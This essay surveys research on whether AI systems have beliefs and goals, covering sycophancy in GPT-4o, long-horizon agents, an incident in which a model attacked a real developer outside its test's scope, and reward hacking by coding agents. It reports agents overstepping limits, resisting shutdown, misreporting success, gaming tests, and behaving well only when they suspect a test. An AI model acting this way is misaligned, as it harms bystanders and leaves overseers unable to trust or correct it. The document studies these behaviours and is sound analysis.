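They illustrate the same distinction between a habit and a strategy with a dog that whines at the door as though it needs the toilet, then runs out to play. The dog may be trying to fool its owner, or it may have learned only that whining opens the door. The test is whether it behaves differently when the owner is clearly sceptical. If it goes on whining in the same way, it probably has a habit and no theory about the owner's beliefs.

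A language model that evaluated loan applications presents the same puzzle. Researchers rewarded it for favouring applicants of certain nationalities, while a monitor penalised any explicit mention of nationality in its summaries. The model learned to describe the disfavoured applicants more critically, which the monitor missed. The model might have been planning to hide its reasons, or it might just have acquired a habit of writing harshly about some applicants. Smith and colleagues lean towards habit because the training task was so narrow, but they think only further tests could show which it was.

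Such tests change the model's situation to see how its actions depend on its beliefs. Smith and colleagues report that this can go wrong because a prompt sometimes seems to change what the model believes. Suppose a chatbot states in one conversation that a bridge is safe, and in another, after reading an invented inspection report, that it is dangerous. The chatbot could be sincere both times. If so, an observer who assumed that its beliefs had stayed the same would think it had lied in one conversation and wrongly ascribe to it a goal of misleading people.

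### Do stated beliefs predict choices?

A chatbot's beliefs could change from one conversation to the next and still guide its choices within each one. In *Beliefs and Behavior in Language Models*, Smolin and Wilder (2026) tested whether a single degree of belief could predict a model's answers to many differently worded questions about the same case.

One set of cases came from Werewolf, a game in which players try to work out who among them is secretly the werewolf. Suppose a model puts the probability that a certain player is the werewolf at 40%. It can then accept a bet that gains two points if this is right and loses one if it is wrong. The expected gain is 0.4 × 2 − 0.6 × 1, or 0.2 points, so a model that acts on its stated belief should accept. In general, a bet that gains *r* points or loses one is worth taking when the probability is above

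1 / (*r* + 1)

For *r* = 2, this threshold is a third. Smolin and Wilder presented each threshold in three equivalent ways. They offered the model the bet, told it to act if the probability was above a third, or told it that missing a werewolf was twice as bad as accusing an innocent player.

Smolin and Wilder used 500 cases from Werewolf, 500 patients who might need a test for kidney disease, and 500 predictions about social science experiments. They gave the model 16 prompts for each case, using three to ask how likely something was and thirteen to ask for a decision. They then looked for a single number for each case that would account for all the answers, and called it the latent belief. They inferred this number from the answers to some prompts and used it to predict the answers to the rest.

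This worked well for highly capable models. Smolin and Wilder's predictions put 80 to 95% of pairs of cases in the right order, compared with 50% for guessing. Using two numbers per case instead of one brought no detectable improvement. For the best models, the answer to the plain question "how probable is it?" gave more than 90% of the predictive power of the full set of answers. The predictions remained accurate for a kind of case or a way of presenting the threshold that the researchers had not used to fit their method.

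Weaker models were much less predictable, and the wording of the prompt affected them more. They often needed a higher probability to act when the prompt described the decision as a bet. Smolin and Wilder don't call this irrational, since people who dislike risk do the same. The effect had largely disappeared in the strongest models.

They also asked whether a model holds these beliefs across conversations or forms them within each one. They had two models reason about the same case five separate times, then asked for a probability several times after each piece of reasoning. About half of the variation in the answers depended on which piece of reasoning preceded them. Evidence from one piece of reasoning still helped to predict answers given after another, though usually less well than evidence from the same piece did. Conversations with the same model therefore tend to start from similar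 beliefs and then diverge.

These results are good evidence that capable chatbots have something that works like belief, at least in one-off decisions with two possible answers. They are weaker evidence of desire, because the prompts specified what to aim for. A model that weighs a missed werewolf twice as heavily as a false accusation is adopting the user's priorities. To find out whether it has priorities of its own, researchers have to give it instructions that don't specify any.

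### A ranking of outcomes

Mantas Mazeika and colleagues tried this in *Utility Engineering* (2025). They gave language models pairs of outcomes, asked which they preferred, and looked for a utility function that would explain their choices. With 500 outcomes there are 124,750 possible pairs. If the choices are coherent, nearly all of them can be predicted from two numbers for each outcome, its average value and how much that value varies. Replacing 124,750 answers with 1,000 numbers is the kind of compression Dennett required of a real pattern. If the choices go in circles, so that the model prefers A to B, B to C and C to A, no such function will fit.

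Larger models made choices that fitted a utility function better and were less often circular, such as preferring A to B, B to C, and C to A. Mazeika and colleagues concluded that models develop value systems as they become more capable. These included values that no developer would have chosen, such as giving more weight to the lives of people from some countries than from others.

Other researchers doubt that such rankings exist apart from the questions used to measure them. In *Randomness, Not Representation* (2025), Ariba Khan, Stephen Casper and Dylan Hadfield-Menell found that leading models' preferences were unstable when the choices were presented differently, and that small differences in method could change an evaluation's result. A question that permits only two answers also forces a model to choose between outcomes even though it may have no preference, and a slight effect of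 the wording can then decide the answer.

The two findings are compatible, because a model's choices can be highly coherent when every question has the same form and still change when the form changes. A utility function is then a good summary of how the model answers one kind of question. Using it to predict how the model will answer another kind would be risky, and using it to predict what the model will do would be riskier still.

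*When Preferences Fail to Become Incentives* (2026) tested whether models' measured preferences affect how they act. People who say they would rather see money go to a hospital than to a yacht club should usually work harder when the hospital will benefit. Across a range of recent models, the paper found that preferences did not act as incentives in this way, so for those models the ranking was not a set of wants in the behavioural sense. The paper did not cover the most advanced models, which might behave differently, as might the same models in other settings.

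### When ChatGPT praised everything

On 25 April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, then the main model behind ChatGPT. Users soon noticed that it praised almost anything they showed it, including terrible business ideas. According to OpenAI, it also encouraged people's doubts, anger and impulsive decisions. Sam Altman called its personality too sycophantic and annoying. Within days, OpenAI changed the hidden instructions that ChatGPT receives before each conversation, then restored an earlier version of the model.

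OpenAI later explained that the update had combined several changes, including a new reward based on users' thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings of replies. Together, these changes seemed to have weakened the main reward, which had been limiting flattery. The new version did well in OpenAI's automated tests, and the users who tried it seemed to like it. Some expert testers thought its behaviour felt slightly off, but OpenAI had no specific test for flattery and released the update.

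One could explain the flattery by saying that ChatGPT wanted to please or that OpenAI had tuned it on approval. Both explanations predict that it would praise the café plan, but they predict different responses to a café owner who finds praise irritating. A system that wanted to please this owner would notice the irritation and try something else, perhaps a blunt list of problems, or it might ask what sort of feedback the owner liked. A system tuned on approval would repeat whatever had won approval from other people in similar conversations.

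A common way of training on ratings shows how strong such a habit can become. Developers reward the model for high scores and penalise it for moving too far from its earlier behaviour. In the ideal case, the odds of one reply against another change as follows:

new odds = old odds × e^(difference in score / *k*)

Here *k* is the strength of the penalty. Suppose a flattering reply and a frank one were equally likely before, and the flattering one scores 0.2 points higher on average. If *k* is 0.1, the odds of flattery rise from 1 to e², or about 7.4. The model will then flatter in 88% of these conversations, even if the raters only slightly preferred flattery.

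The scores depend on both the user's message and the reply. If raters rewarded frank replies to people who asked for frankness, the model would learn to be frank when asked. So a chatbot that stops flattering on request may want to please, or it may have learned one more rule about what people approve of. It would be more informative to apply the test Smith and colleagues suggest for the dog and have the user show displeasure in a way that training is unlikely to have covered.

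The complaints of April 2025 favour the description in terms of approval, because the compliments continued even though many people found them tiresome. But the complaints are a biased sample, since users whose tastes ChatGPT had matched had less reason to complain. A controlled test would give ChatGPT the same café plan from users with different tastes and measure how well it adjusted to each.

Knowing what OpenAI rewarded also helps to explain why the users who tried the update liked a model that so many others came to dislike. A thumbs-up records how someone feels about one reply. That person may enjoy the first compliment but tire of them after a few days, or may act on bad advice and regret it a month later. OpenAI acknowledged that it had given too much weight to short-term feedback, much as YouTube had once relied too heavily on clicks. Optimising for thumbs-ups when this makes the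 advice worse is similar to reward hacking, though milder.

"It wants to please" was still a useful description for an ordinary user that week, because it was short and correctly predicted that ChatGPT would praise a poem, a diet and a plan to resign by email. But it would have been a poor guide to stopping the flattery. Someone who wanted to please could learn from the complaints that flattery was failing and stop unprompted, whereas GPT-4o needed its developer to intervene. Smith and colleagues think developers can probably deal with sycophancy by measuring it and adjusting the usual training, because a model that flatters out of habit doesn't hide the habit from the people measuring it.

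## The agent on a long task: does persistence amount to wanting?

An agent has much more opportunity to persist than a chatbot that answers a single message, even if both are built on the same model. A surrounding program, which engineers call a scaffold, lets the model run commands and open files, shows it the results, and calls it again until the job is finished. If the agent's code fails a test, it can rewrite the code and try again, hundreds of times if necessary. In November 2023, when such agents could still do very little, Nate Soares argued that any AI able to do long tasks would also want things. Soares led the Machine Intelligence Research Institute, which Karnofsky had reviewed in 2012 under an earlier name.

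### Why a long task needs a steady target

Soares (2023), in *Ability to solve long-horizon tasks correlates with wanting things*, replied to people who thought language models had turned out to want very little, and who wondered when those worried about goal-driven AI would take notice. He pointed out that the models were also bad at long tasks, such as large engineering projects or a series of novels with a lot of foreshadowing, and he thought this was more or less the same fact as their wanting very little.

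He argues that an agent on a long task will meet obstacles it didn't plan for, because the world is large and the agent can observe only part of it. If it took up a new aim after every surprise, it would rarely finish anything. To succeed, it has to work out what went wrong and find another way to the same result. An agent that does this reliably wants the result in the behavioural sense.

Soares wrote that nobody would say a blender wants to blend apples, an example he borrowed from his colleague Eliezer Yudkowsky. But people might say so if the blender spat out oranges, crawled to the pantry, filled itself with apples and plugged itself in.

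Repairing errors can greatly improve an agent's chance of completing a long task. Suppose a task takes 1,000 steps, and each step has a 1% chance of an error that will ruin the result unless the agent repairs it. An agent that never notices its errors will succeed with probability 0.99^1000, or about one time in 23,000. An agent that repairs 99 of every 100 errors has a 0.01% chance of ruining the task at each step, so it will succeed with probability 0.9999^1000, or about 90% of the time.

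An agent could also reach 90% without repairing anything, if it made only one error in 10,000 steps. Success at a long task is therefore evidence of steady pursuit only if some of the problems come from outside the agent and it could not have prevented them by being careful.

Soares admitted that the link between long tasks and wanting seemed almost tautological to him. That makes it hard to deny but limits what follows from it. He counted chess programs as wanting to win to some extent, yet the chess program Leela does nothing to stop someone from unplugging it. Unlike Leela, an agent that can run commands on a computer may be able to interfere with whatever would stop it, but its skill at getting around other obstacles doesn't show whether it will.

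Soares thought persistence might amount to wanting. He also claimed, with less argument, that the target an agent pursues need not be the one its developers trained it for. His example was early humans, who wanted good meals, warm nights and admiring friends. Satisfying these wants led to descendants until people invented birth control. The CoinRun agent that ran past the coin had also pursued a different target from the one it was trained for. Soares wrote that if an agent had the wrong target and was very good at overcoming obstacles, a person trying to shut it down would be "just another wrench" in its plans. Palisade Research reported in 2025 that some models had interfered with a mechanism meant to shut them down before they finished a task.

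Soares and Yudkowsky made the argument again in the third chapter of *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies* (2025). *Learning to Want*, the chapter's online supplement, defines wanting in nearly the same way but makes a stronger claim. In 2023 Soares described wanting and success at long tasks as two aspects of the same thing, whereas the supplement says that building AI capable of impressive enough things will tend to *cause* it to want things. Training is the obvious candidate for how this would happen, because it strengthens whatever leads to finished tasks, including the habit of trying again.

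### Told what to want

Paul Christiano, who helped develop the method of training chatbots on human ratings, replied to Soares that a system could complete long tasks while wanting only what it was told to want. If an agent finds good ways to get whatever its instructions name, people can change what it wants by changing the instructions. He thought that the argument for danger needed a different sense of wanting, in which people can't control or test what the system wants, and that Soares had slipped from the first sense to the second.

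Other readers suggested that the wanting might lie in the scaffold, because the model only proposes the next step while the scaffold keeps calling it until the work is done. A commenter also predicted that AI would come to do long tasks without having goals that carried over from one situation to another.

A later reviewer of the post found its main point obvious but worth having. Someone worried about AI would report as good news that language models don't try hard to reach distant goals, while an investor would report the same fact as bad news. The reviewer didn't think the post showed that disaster was likely, and listed three ways to avoid it. An agent could want both to finish its task and to act with integrity, with integrity taking priority when the two conflicted. Developers could design the agent's desire to finish its task so that it never made turning against people seem attractive.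 Or people could decline to build such agents, which would mean resisting the market demand that has favoured them so far.

### From one hour to 27

All these people were talking about machines that did not yet exist. The best evidence of what has happened since comes from METR, which estimates how long a task an AI agent can manage. METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the method. METR pays skilled professionals to attempt software, machine learning and security tasks, and uses their times to measure how long each task is. It then fits a curve to each agent's results. In simplified form,

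chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

where *t* is the time a skilled person needs, *b* sets how quickly success falls as tasks get longer, and *h* is the agent's *time horizon*, the length at which it succeeds half the time. If *b* is 1, an agent with a two-hour horizon will succeed at an eight-hour task 20% of the time.

In March 2025 the longest time horizon was about an hour. *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly* (Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues, 2026) reports that by November 2026 public models had reached up to 27 hours on a new and harder set of tasks, and that horizons were doubling about every 3.6 months.

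The exact figures are less certain than the trend. *Robustness check of METR's time horizon trend* (ErnestScribbler, 2026) reanalysed METR's earlier data to allow for errors in the human times. The doubling time never changed by more than 10%, but a plausible systematic error could make the horizons 2.3 times too long or too short. If the same error applied to the 27-hour figure, the true horizon could be anywhere from about 12 to 62 hours. Some doublings are also harder than others. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) found that two-minute and thirty-minute tasks are almost equally difficult for AI, so going from 3 minutes to 30 was much easier than going from 30 minutes to 5 hours.

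A horizon of 27 hours doesn't mean that an agent works for 27 hours, since agents are typically several times faster than people on the tasks they complete. But METR tries to choose tasks that call for something like the persistence Soares described. It doesn't count a thousand one-hour maths problems as a thousand-hour task, because a thousand people could do one each. Its typical long task is more like repairing a complicated system in which every fix exposes a new fault that makes sense only to someone who remembers what they have already tried.

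Part of the improvement may have come from making fewer errors. METR notes that agents often write in one go what a person would write in several attempts. Its tasks are also tidier than most real work, with clear instructions and automatic scoring, and agents did worse on messier ones. Messy tasks are the most likely to involve surprises from outside, so the horizons probably overstate how well agents cope with the obstacles that matter most to Soares's argument.

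Brown, Du Toit and colleagues measured such qualities more directly in *Precursors, Proxies, and Predictive Models for Long-Horizon Tasks*. They compared agents' scores on simple tests of persistence, dexterity and adaptability with the agents' results on SWE-bench, a collection of real programming problems. An adaptability test based on developmental psychology had a correlation of 0.95 with SWE-bench, where 1 is perfect. Soares would have expected this, but so would anyone who thought some models were simply better at everything. One test that took only about ten steps also correlated strongly with many much longer ones.

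Agents don't always keep to their goals. In *Evaluating Goal Drift in Language Model Agents* (2025), Rauno Arike and colleagues gave agents a goal and then pressured them to pursue a different one. Every agent drifted to some extent, although the best held to its goal almost perfectly for more than 100,000 tokens (words or word fragments). The agents also became more likely to drift into repeating patterns from earlier in their record as it grew.

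Christiano's reply has held up well as an account of where an agent's target comes from. METR gives the same model more than a hundred different tasks, and the model works toward whichever one it is given. An observer can therefore predict what result an agent will pursue by reading its instructions. The prediction that goals don't carry over between tasks has held up for the same reason, since an agent that spends a day repairing a database doesn't go back to working on databases the next day unless instructed to.

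An agent could take every target from its user and still show the same willingness, or unwillingness, to do harm in pursuing each one. A taxi driver goes wherever the passengers ask and so has no favourite destination, but may break the speed limit on every trip, which no one could learn from the passengers' instructions.

### A good fit so far

If a model has completed a hundred programming tasks, its record fits the description "it wants to finish what it is given". If none of those tasks could be finished more easily by breaking a limit, the record also fits both "it wants to finish by any means available" and "it wants to finish within limits that its user would accept".

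Rohin Shah's objection that a good fit so far doesn't guarantee a good fit in new situations applies here. In the comments on *Grokking the Intentional Stance*, Shah raised it against a common argument that AI could cause a catastrophe. People who make this argument expect a system to do something it has never done before, because they think it will be an agent with the wrong goal. But if being an agent only means that the intentional stance predicts a system well, calling a system an agent doesn't explain what it will do in the future. Shah thought a reason to expect the new behavior might come from details of how the system works, trends across many systems, or knowledge of which solutions training tends to find.

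In reply, jbkjr, who wrote the post, said that observers could require an ascribed goal to predict what the system will do in unfamiliar situations as well as familiar ones. Such a goal would have to correspond closely to the processes that produce the behaviour, so the observer would need to make further assumptions about how the system is built, and those could be wrong. But jbkjr wanted to keep the intentional stance as the account of what an agent *is*, because it specifies what investigators have to explain.

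METR's trend supplies a little of the missing evidence, since it is a good reason to expect that agents will complete longer tasks next year and so be able to overcome more obstacles. But it doesn't help in choosing among the three descriptions of the hundred tasks. That requires putting the agent in a situation where the descriptions lead to different predictions.

### Water and bird

Christopher Summerfield and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (AISI) set out what such a test requires in *Lessons from a Chimp* (2025). They compared research on whether AI systems "scheme", or pursue hidden goals, with attempts in the 1960s and 1970s to teach apes sign language. A chimpanzee named Washoe signed "water" and then "bird" near a swan. She may have invented a name for the swan, as her admirers thought, or she may have been signing about the water and then about the bird. Another chimpanzee,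 Nim, seemed to produce sentences, but when the psychologist Herbert Terrace studied recordings of the lessons, he found that Nim was largely copying signs his teachers had just made.

Summerfield and colleagues saw the same weaknesses in much of the work on scheming. Researchers relied on striking anecdotes, often had no control condition, and described the results in terms of human motives without a clear theory of what those terms meant. Summerfield and colleagues did not conclude that the risk was imaginary. They recommended ordinary experimental practice, in which researchers state a hypothesis, say what would count against it, and vary the situation to test it.

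In July 2026, during an AISI test of its hacking ability, Anthropic's model Mythos 5 took unauthorised action against a real software developer who had nothing to do with the test. AISI (2026) says no harm resulted. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026) reports that in nine of 43 runs, Mythos 5 took actions outside the test that affected real people or organisations.

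Mythos 5's task was to retrieve a protected piece of data from a simulated network, and its written reasoning described the developer as a "persona", a character made up for the exercise. The attack could therefore have been an honest mistake by an agent that would never knowingly have harmed anyone. But Mythos 5 might have gone ahead even if it had known the developer was real. A transcript of the incident fits both explanations.

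### Replaying the incident

To separate them, Järviniemi, Souly and colleagues (2026), in *Alignment Investigation of Mythos 5's behaviour*, replayed the incident in a simulation with no internet connection. A model can take in only so much text at once, so on a long task it occasionally replaces the record of its work with a summary and continues from that. The researchers took the summary from just before the attack and edited it.

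They first removed misleading words such as "persona". Then they added up to 16 clarifications, which suggested or stated that the developer was a real person unconnected with the test and that the agent was on the real internet. They did 25 runs of Mythos 5 with no clarifications, 25 with two, and so on up to 16, using different combinations. In separate runs, they stopped the model and asked it about the developer and the limits of its task.

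With about four clarifications, Mythos 5 usually said, correctly, that an attack would harm a real person and was outside the scope of the test. But it continued the attack in all 25 runs even with 16 clarifications. When the researchers then added a section to the summary telling it not to attack, it continued in only three of 25 runs.

| What Mythos 5 supposedly wanted | What it should do in the replays | What it did |
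|---|---|---|
| To avoid harming people, though it had its facts wrong | Stop once the summary made the facts clear | Continued in 25 of 25 runs |
| To finish the task, whatever anyone said | Ignore an order not to attack | Stopped in 22 of 25 runs |
| To finish the task, obeying direct orders but giving little weight to harm | Continue despite the facts, but usually stop when ordered | Both |

The description in the last row is longer than the others, but it is the only one that predicts both results. It also fits the runs that stopped. Across ten models, agents that gave up the attack typically left in place whatever they had already done to the developer. An agent that stopped out of concern for the developer would probably have tried to undo it.

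Changing one fact at a time would have shown which clarifications affected Mythos 5's answers. This hardly matters for its conduct, because all 16 clarifications together had no effect on it.

The gap between answers and conduct is a problem for anyone who hopes to learn an agent's goals by asking. Smolin and Wilder found that capable models' stated probabilities predicted their choices well, but each case they tested called for a single decision. In the middle of a long task, Mythos 5's answer to "would this harm a real person?" did not predict what it would do next. Five of the six other models in Järviniemi and colleagues' main comparison also often continued the attack in situations where, when asked, they said it would do harm. For three of those five, the gap nearly disappeared when they were asked only whether the developer was real.

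### Reasons that all point one way

When the researchers asked Mythos 5 whether the developer was real, it often gave bad reasons for saying no. The researchers listed 15 kinds of bad reason, all supporting the conclusion that the developer was invented. Mythos 5 cited the developer's use of AI coding tools, which many real programmers also use. It argued that the exercise must have a solution, so the developer blocking the way must be part of the exercise. In 12% of its answers, it cited the 2026 dates as evidence that the world was artificial, although the year really was 2026.

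As the task went on, Mythos 5 became more likely to answer that the developer was simulated, although it had found no good evidence for this. Järviniemi and colleagues call this pattern "motivated reasoning" and think the motive was probably to complete the assigned task. A model that was merely bad at judging evidence would presumably make mistakes in both directions. They found that less capable Anthropic models gave fewer bad reasons, so a general lack of ability can't explain the pattern.

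McGregor and colleagues proved that an observer can't cleanly separate an agent's beliefs from its goals by watching what it does. Even the beliefs Mythos 5 states seem to depend partly on its goal. An observer who treated "the developer is fake" as a belief independent of its plan would expect contrary evidence to stop the attack, but the belief tended to follow the plan, so there is less reason to expect that.

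The conclusions about reasoning are less secure than those about behaviour, because they rely on the models' written reasoning, which may not show what actually determined their actions. But the evidence of the 25 continued attacks doesn't depend on how that reasoning is interpreted.

### Starting an attack and carrying one on

The results in the table leave open one rival explanation, that Mythos 5 was only continuing the plan in its summary. The replays can't rule this out because they began with the attack already under way.

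AISI also built 100 new simulated security tests in which the summary described only failed attempts at the permitted task, so any attack on an outsider had to be the agent's own idea. Mythos 5 attacked an outsider and got as far as trying to deliver harmful code in 60% of runs, so continuing earlier work can't fully explain its behavior. It may explain much of the behavior of some other models. Opus 5, Mythos 5.1 and GPT-5.5 often continued the attack in the replays, but in the new tests they reached the final stage in 1% of runs or fewer. The comparison is rough, because preparations also counted as continuing in the replays. Still, "it wants to finish the task even at a stranger's expense" describes Mythos 5 much better than it describes GPT-5.5. For GPT-5.5, "it tends to continue what its notes say it was doing" may be closer.

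These results also bear on the suggestion that the wanting lies in the scaffold. Every model faced the same 100 scenarios through the same simulator, and the rate ranged from 60% for Mythos 5 to zero for Opus 5.5 and GPT-5.5, so the differences must come mostly from the models. But the summary that carries the task from one stretch of work to the next also matters, since adding a few lines to it stopped Mythos 5 in 22 runs out of 25. The readiness to attack came from the model, but its plan was partly stored in a document that anyone with access could edit. If we must say which of them did the wanting, the best candidate is the model, the scaffold and the notes together, though a developer who wants to change the behaviour needs to know what each contributes.

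The reasons agents gave for not attacking also help predict what they will do. When Mythos 5, Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 held back, they mostly cited practical barriers, such as being unable to create an account. Opus 5 and several others mostly reasoned that an attack would be harmful or outside the task. An observer should expect the agents that cited barriers to attack more often if those barriers were gone, even though an agent of either kind that had never attacked would have the same record. Opus 5 looks more like the reviewer's first way out, an agent that works hard at its task but puts another aim first when the two conflict.

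The newest models are the hardest to judge. Anthropic's later models attacked far less often than Mythos 5, and Opus 5.5 never got as far as developing an attack. But they were much more likely to suspect that someone was testing their conduct, a possibility Mythos 5 raised in only 2% of runs. Järviniemi and colleagues therefore can't say whether the later models have better aims or are better at recognising tests.

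This is a form of Shah's objection that more tests of the same kind can't answer. A model that always respects the limits of its task and one that respects them only when it thinks someone is checking will behave the same way in every test they recognise. An investigator could look for a difference in records of ordinary use, or change whatever inside the model represents being tested and see whether its behaviour changes too. Ordinary use is an imperfect control, because models sometimes mistake real work for a simulation. OpenAI found them doing so in 0.76% of its internal traffic.

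## The coding agent that cheats on its tests: which goals does training select?

When two descriptions of an agent fit every test, an investigator can still ask which one its training would have favoured. Rohin Shah listed this kind of knowledge as a possible reason to expect a description to hold in new situations. Coding agents are a good case for trying this approach, because their developers know what they rewarded and the agents sometimes do something else.

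Suppose a developer trains an agent on programming tasks. After each attempt, software runs tests on the agent's code and awards points for passing them. A reward model, trained to predict people's ratings, adds a score for how good the work looks. The developer wants correct code, but the agent could also score well by rewriting the tests, or by finding the answer a test checks for and returning it without calculating it. *Reward hacking* means scoring well on the measure used in training or testing without doing the intended task. The US standards agency NIST describes it as a long-known problem with reinforcement learning that developers must design their training tasks to avoid.

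Agents also do this in ordinary work. *Measuring coding agent misalignment in the wild* (Zhang, 2026) examined 8,600 real coding sessions and found severe misrepresentations of success in about 2% of them. One agent, asked to update a set of tests, deleted one that kept failing and then reported that it had updated them all. It may have wanted its user to think the job was done, or cheerful reports may simply have earned high scores in training.

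### How a motive gains influence

The behavioural selection model, published in December 2025, is a method for working out which motives training will favour. It starts from *cognitive patterns*, which are computations inside an AI that affect what it does. Some are close to reflexes, such as closing every open bracket in the code. Others are motivations, which push the AI towards actions it expects to bring about some outcome, such as passing the tests. Ascribing a motivation in this sense is a way of summarising how the AI chooses, much as Dennett would.

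A pattern has influence if the AI would act differently without it. Reinforcement learning shifts influence from some patterns to others. If the agent reads an error message before editing its code and then earns a high reward, training strengthens whatever led it to read the message. Training also weakens whatever led it to guess at a repair that failed. After many thousands of tasks, the most influential patterns will tend to be those that led to the most reward, and they will keep guiding the agent after its release.

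A causal graph represents this process, with each arrow meaning "helps to cause". For the coding agent, the main line is:

actions → tests passed and reward-model score → reward → influence after release → whatever that influence achieves

To judge how well a pattern will do, an observer works out which actions it would favour, then follows the arrows on the graph to see how much those actions add to the pattern's own influence. For a motivation, it is quicker to find the wanted outcome on the graph and ask whether a capable agent pursuing it would also earn reward. If so, training will strengthen the motivation.

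Which goals training selects can depend on what the agent is able to do. Suppose the training software copies each reward into a log file, and an agent wants high numbers in that file. As long as it can't edit the file, it has to pass tests to get them, and training strengthens its desire. If it learns to edit the file, it can get high numbers without passing any tests. Those edits don't change the rewards used in training, so training no longer strengthens the desire.

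### Three motives that earn the same reward

An agent could earn the highest possible reward in this training because it wants reward, or because it wants the influence over later behaviour that reward brings. It could also have a more distant goal, which it can pursue only if its developer releases it with that goal intact. The usual example is a world with as many paperclips as possible. Or it could have several narrow aims, such as passing any visible test, writing summaries that the reward model scores highly, and copying the expected output when a calculation looks hard.

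| What the agent wants | Why it earns reward in training | What it might do after release |
|---|---|---|
| Reward or influence | Reward is what it wants, or leads directly to it | Keep trying to satisfy whatever grades or selects it |
| A distant goal | It needs to keep its influence until it can pursue the goal | Try to gain power, for example by disabling oversight |
| A patchwork of narrow aims | Each aim pays in the tasks where it applies | Behave much as in training, and less predictably in unfamiliar tasks |

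*Clarifying the role of the behavioral selection model* emphasises that agents that behave almost identically in training can behave radically differently afterwards. As an agent that wants reward becomes more capable, it should find new ways to get it, possibly including manipulating people. An agent that cheats because of a collection of habits is much less likely to invent a strategy unlike anything it did in training.

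Developers can try to separate these motives by credibly offering the agent a high reward for doing something harmful or useless. An agent that wants reward should accept, even if it knows that its developer will then try to train the motive away. An agent that wants influence or has a distant goal should refuse, to avoid being found out. An agent that does what its developer intends would also refuse, so a refusal doesn't show which of these three kinds of agent it is.

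Tests like this also become part of the selection. A developer who sees an agent take the offer will probably retrain it instead of releasing it, so wanting reward becomes less of an advantage. But an agent that wants to be released has a reason to behave well whenever its developer might be watching. If the developer keeps retraining the agent until it passes the same few tests, it may learn only to recognise them, which was the worry about Anthropic's newest models.

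A distant goal has disadvantages of its own. The agent has to tell staged opportunities to misbehave from real ones, and a single mistake could expose it. It might also give up reward to pursue its goal in another way, such as by copying itself to another computer. The three motives lead to equal reward only if the agent understands its situation and chooses well.

### What one faulty test in ten can do

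"Write correct code", the motive the developer intended, is missing from the table because it doesn't earn the highest reward when some tests are faulty. If each task has one test worth one point, and a tenth of the tests reject correct code, an agent that always writes correct code earns an average of 0.9 points per task. An agent that wants to pass the tests earns 1.0, because it writes correct code for the sound tests and whatever code passes the faulty ones.

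To see how much this difference matters, imagine that the two motives share control of the agent, and that each update multiplies a motive's share by e^(*s* × its reward), where *s* is the step size. The shares then shrink in proportion so that they still add up to one. After *n* updates,

final odds = starting odds × e^(*s* × *n* × difference in reward)

If the motives start with equal shares, the step size is 0.1 and there are 1,000 updates, the exponent is 0.1 × 1,000 × 0.1, or 10. The odds in favour of "pass the tests" become e^10, or about 22,000 to 1. The sound tests don't affect these odds, because both motives earn the same reward on them.

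| Share of tests that are faulty | Starting odds for "pass the tests" | Updates | Final odds for "pass the tests" |
|---|---|---|---|
| 10% | 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 22,000 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 1 | 100 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 1% | 1 to 1 | 1,000 | 2.7 to 1 |
| 10% | 1 to 1,000,000 | 1,000 | 1 to 45 |
| 10% | 0 | Any number | 0 |

The last row matters because training can strengthen only what an agent does. If the agent never tries to satisfy a faulty test, it never earns the extra point. Current models probably finish training without discovering some cheats that would have earned high reward. In some experiments, Anthropic reportedly found it very hard to get Claude to discover cheats without first giving it documents or instructions about them.

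Monitoring changes the calculation too. Suppose the developer catches a fraction *c* of the agent's attempts to satisfy faulty tests, and deducts a point for each one instead of awarding it. The agent then averages 1 − 2*c* points per attempt, while correct code still earns nothing, so training favors correct code if the developer catches more than half of the attempts. Monitoring also gives an advantage to any kind of cheating that the developer's checks usually miss.

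No real network divides its control between two complete motives like this. "Write correct code" and "pass the tests" would use mostly the same skills, and an update to one would affect the other. The calculation shows which way training pushes and how quickly a small difference can add up, but not what a particular agent will want. For instance, an agent could keep a desire for correct code alongside a narrow habit of writing whatever passes a faulty test.

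Training could also change what the agent believes without changing what it wants. An agent that wants to do what its developer wants, but loses points whenever it refuses to copy an expected answer, might come to believe that the developer likes copied answers. It would then cheat as often as an agent that only wants to pass. But if the developer convinced it that copied answers were unwelcome, it should stop, whereas the agent that only wants to pass would continue.

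### Does a rewarded agent want reward?

Alex Turner (2022) argued in *Reward is not the optimization target* that reinforcement learning doesn't necessarily produce agents that want reward, even though textbooks describe it as a way of maximising a reward signal. Reward strengthens the thoughts and decisions that led up to it. When someone goes out for pizza with friends and enjoys the first bite, their brain strengthens thoughts such as "the pizza shop is nearby" and "it will be fun to see my friends". It strengthens "this will activate my reward circuitry" only if they were thinking that.

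Turner imagined a person training a robot to put away trash by pressing a button each time it does. The robot may eventually understand that the button changes how it will behave. But its training has strengthened thoughts about trash, so it has no obvious reason to press the button itself. Doing so would turn it into a robot that presses buttons, and less trash would get put away, so a robot that wants the trash gone has a reason to leave the button alone.

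Turner answered the objection that the trainer has selected for high reward by arguing that this selects equally for whatever always accompanies reward. If an agent earns reward only by reaching a goal, and the goal is the only red object in sight, training favours seeking red as strongly as seeking reward. CoinRun's agent, which learned to run right, fits this argument. So does evolution, which selected people for passing on genes without making that their main desire.

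Some algorithms are mathematically guaranteed to find the behaviour with the highest reward, but Turner pointed out that these guarantees require conditions that the real world doesn't meet, such as thorough exploration. If they held in practice, a person whose brain learned by such an algorithm would be bound to discover that cocaine was highly rewarding and travel across the world to get it. But people can decide never to try cocaine. Similarly, an agent that never presses its reward button will never learn to like pressing it.

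Paul Christiano was sceptical. He argued that an agent that understands its situation well and picks the actions it expects to be rewarded will tend to score higher than one that tries to complete the task, so training should favour the reward-seeking agent over time. He thought limited exploration would protect the desire to complete the task only if reward and task completion matched perfectly in practice, which he called an extremely strong condition.

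Another commenter, Steve Byrnes, suggested that an agent might come to want task completion early on, while it still matched reward. By the time the agent understood the difference, it might deliberately avoid experiences that would change what it wanted. Lukas Finnveden found this plausible if reward and task completion differed only in rare and dramatic cases, such as seizing the button. He found it less plausible if they always differed slightly, as when an AI trained on human ratings can nearly always get slightly higher ratings by working out what the rater will like.

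Coding agents are much closer to Finnveden's second situation, because faulty tests and imperfect reward models turn up throughout their training. Turner's argument shows that reinforcement learning doesn't automatically make an agent want reward, but it gives much less reason to think that an agent will keep wanting correct code when something else regularly earns more reward.

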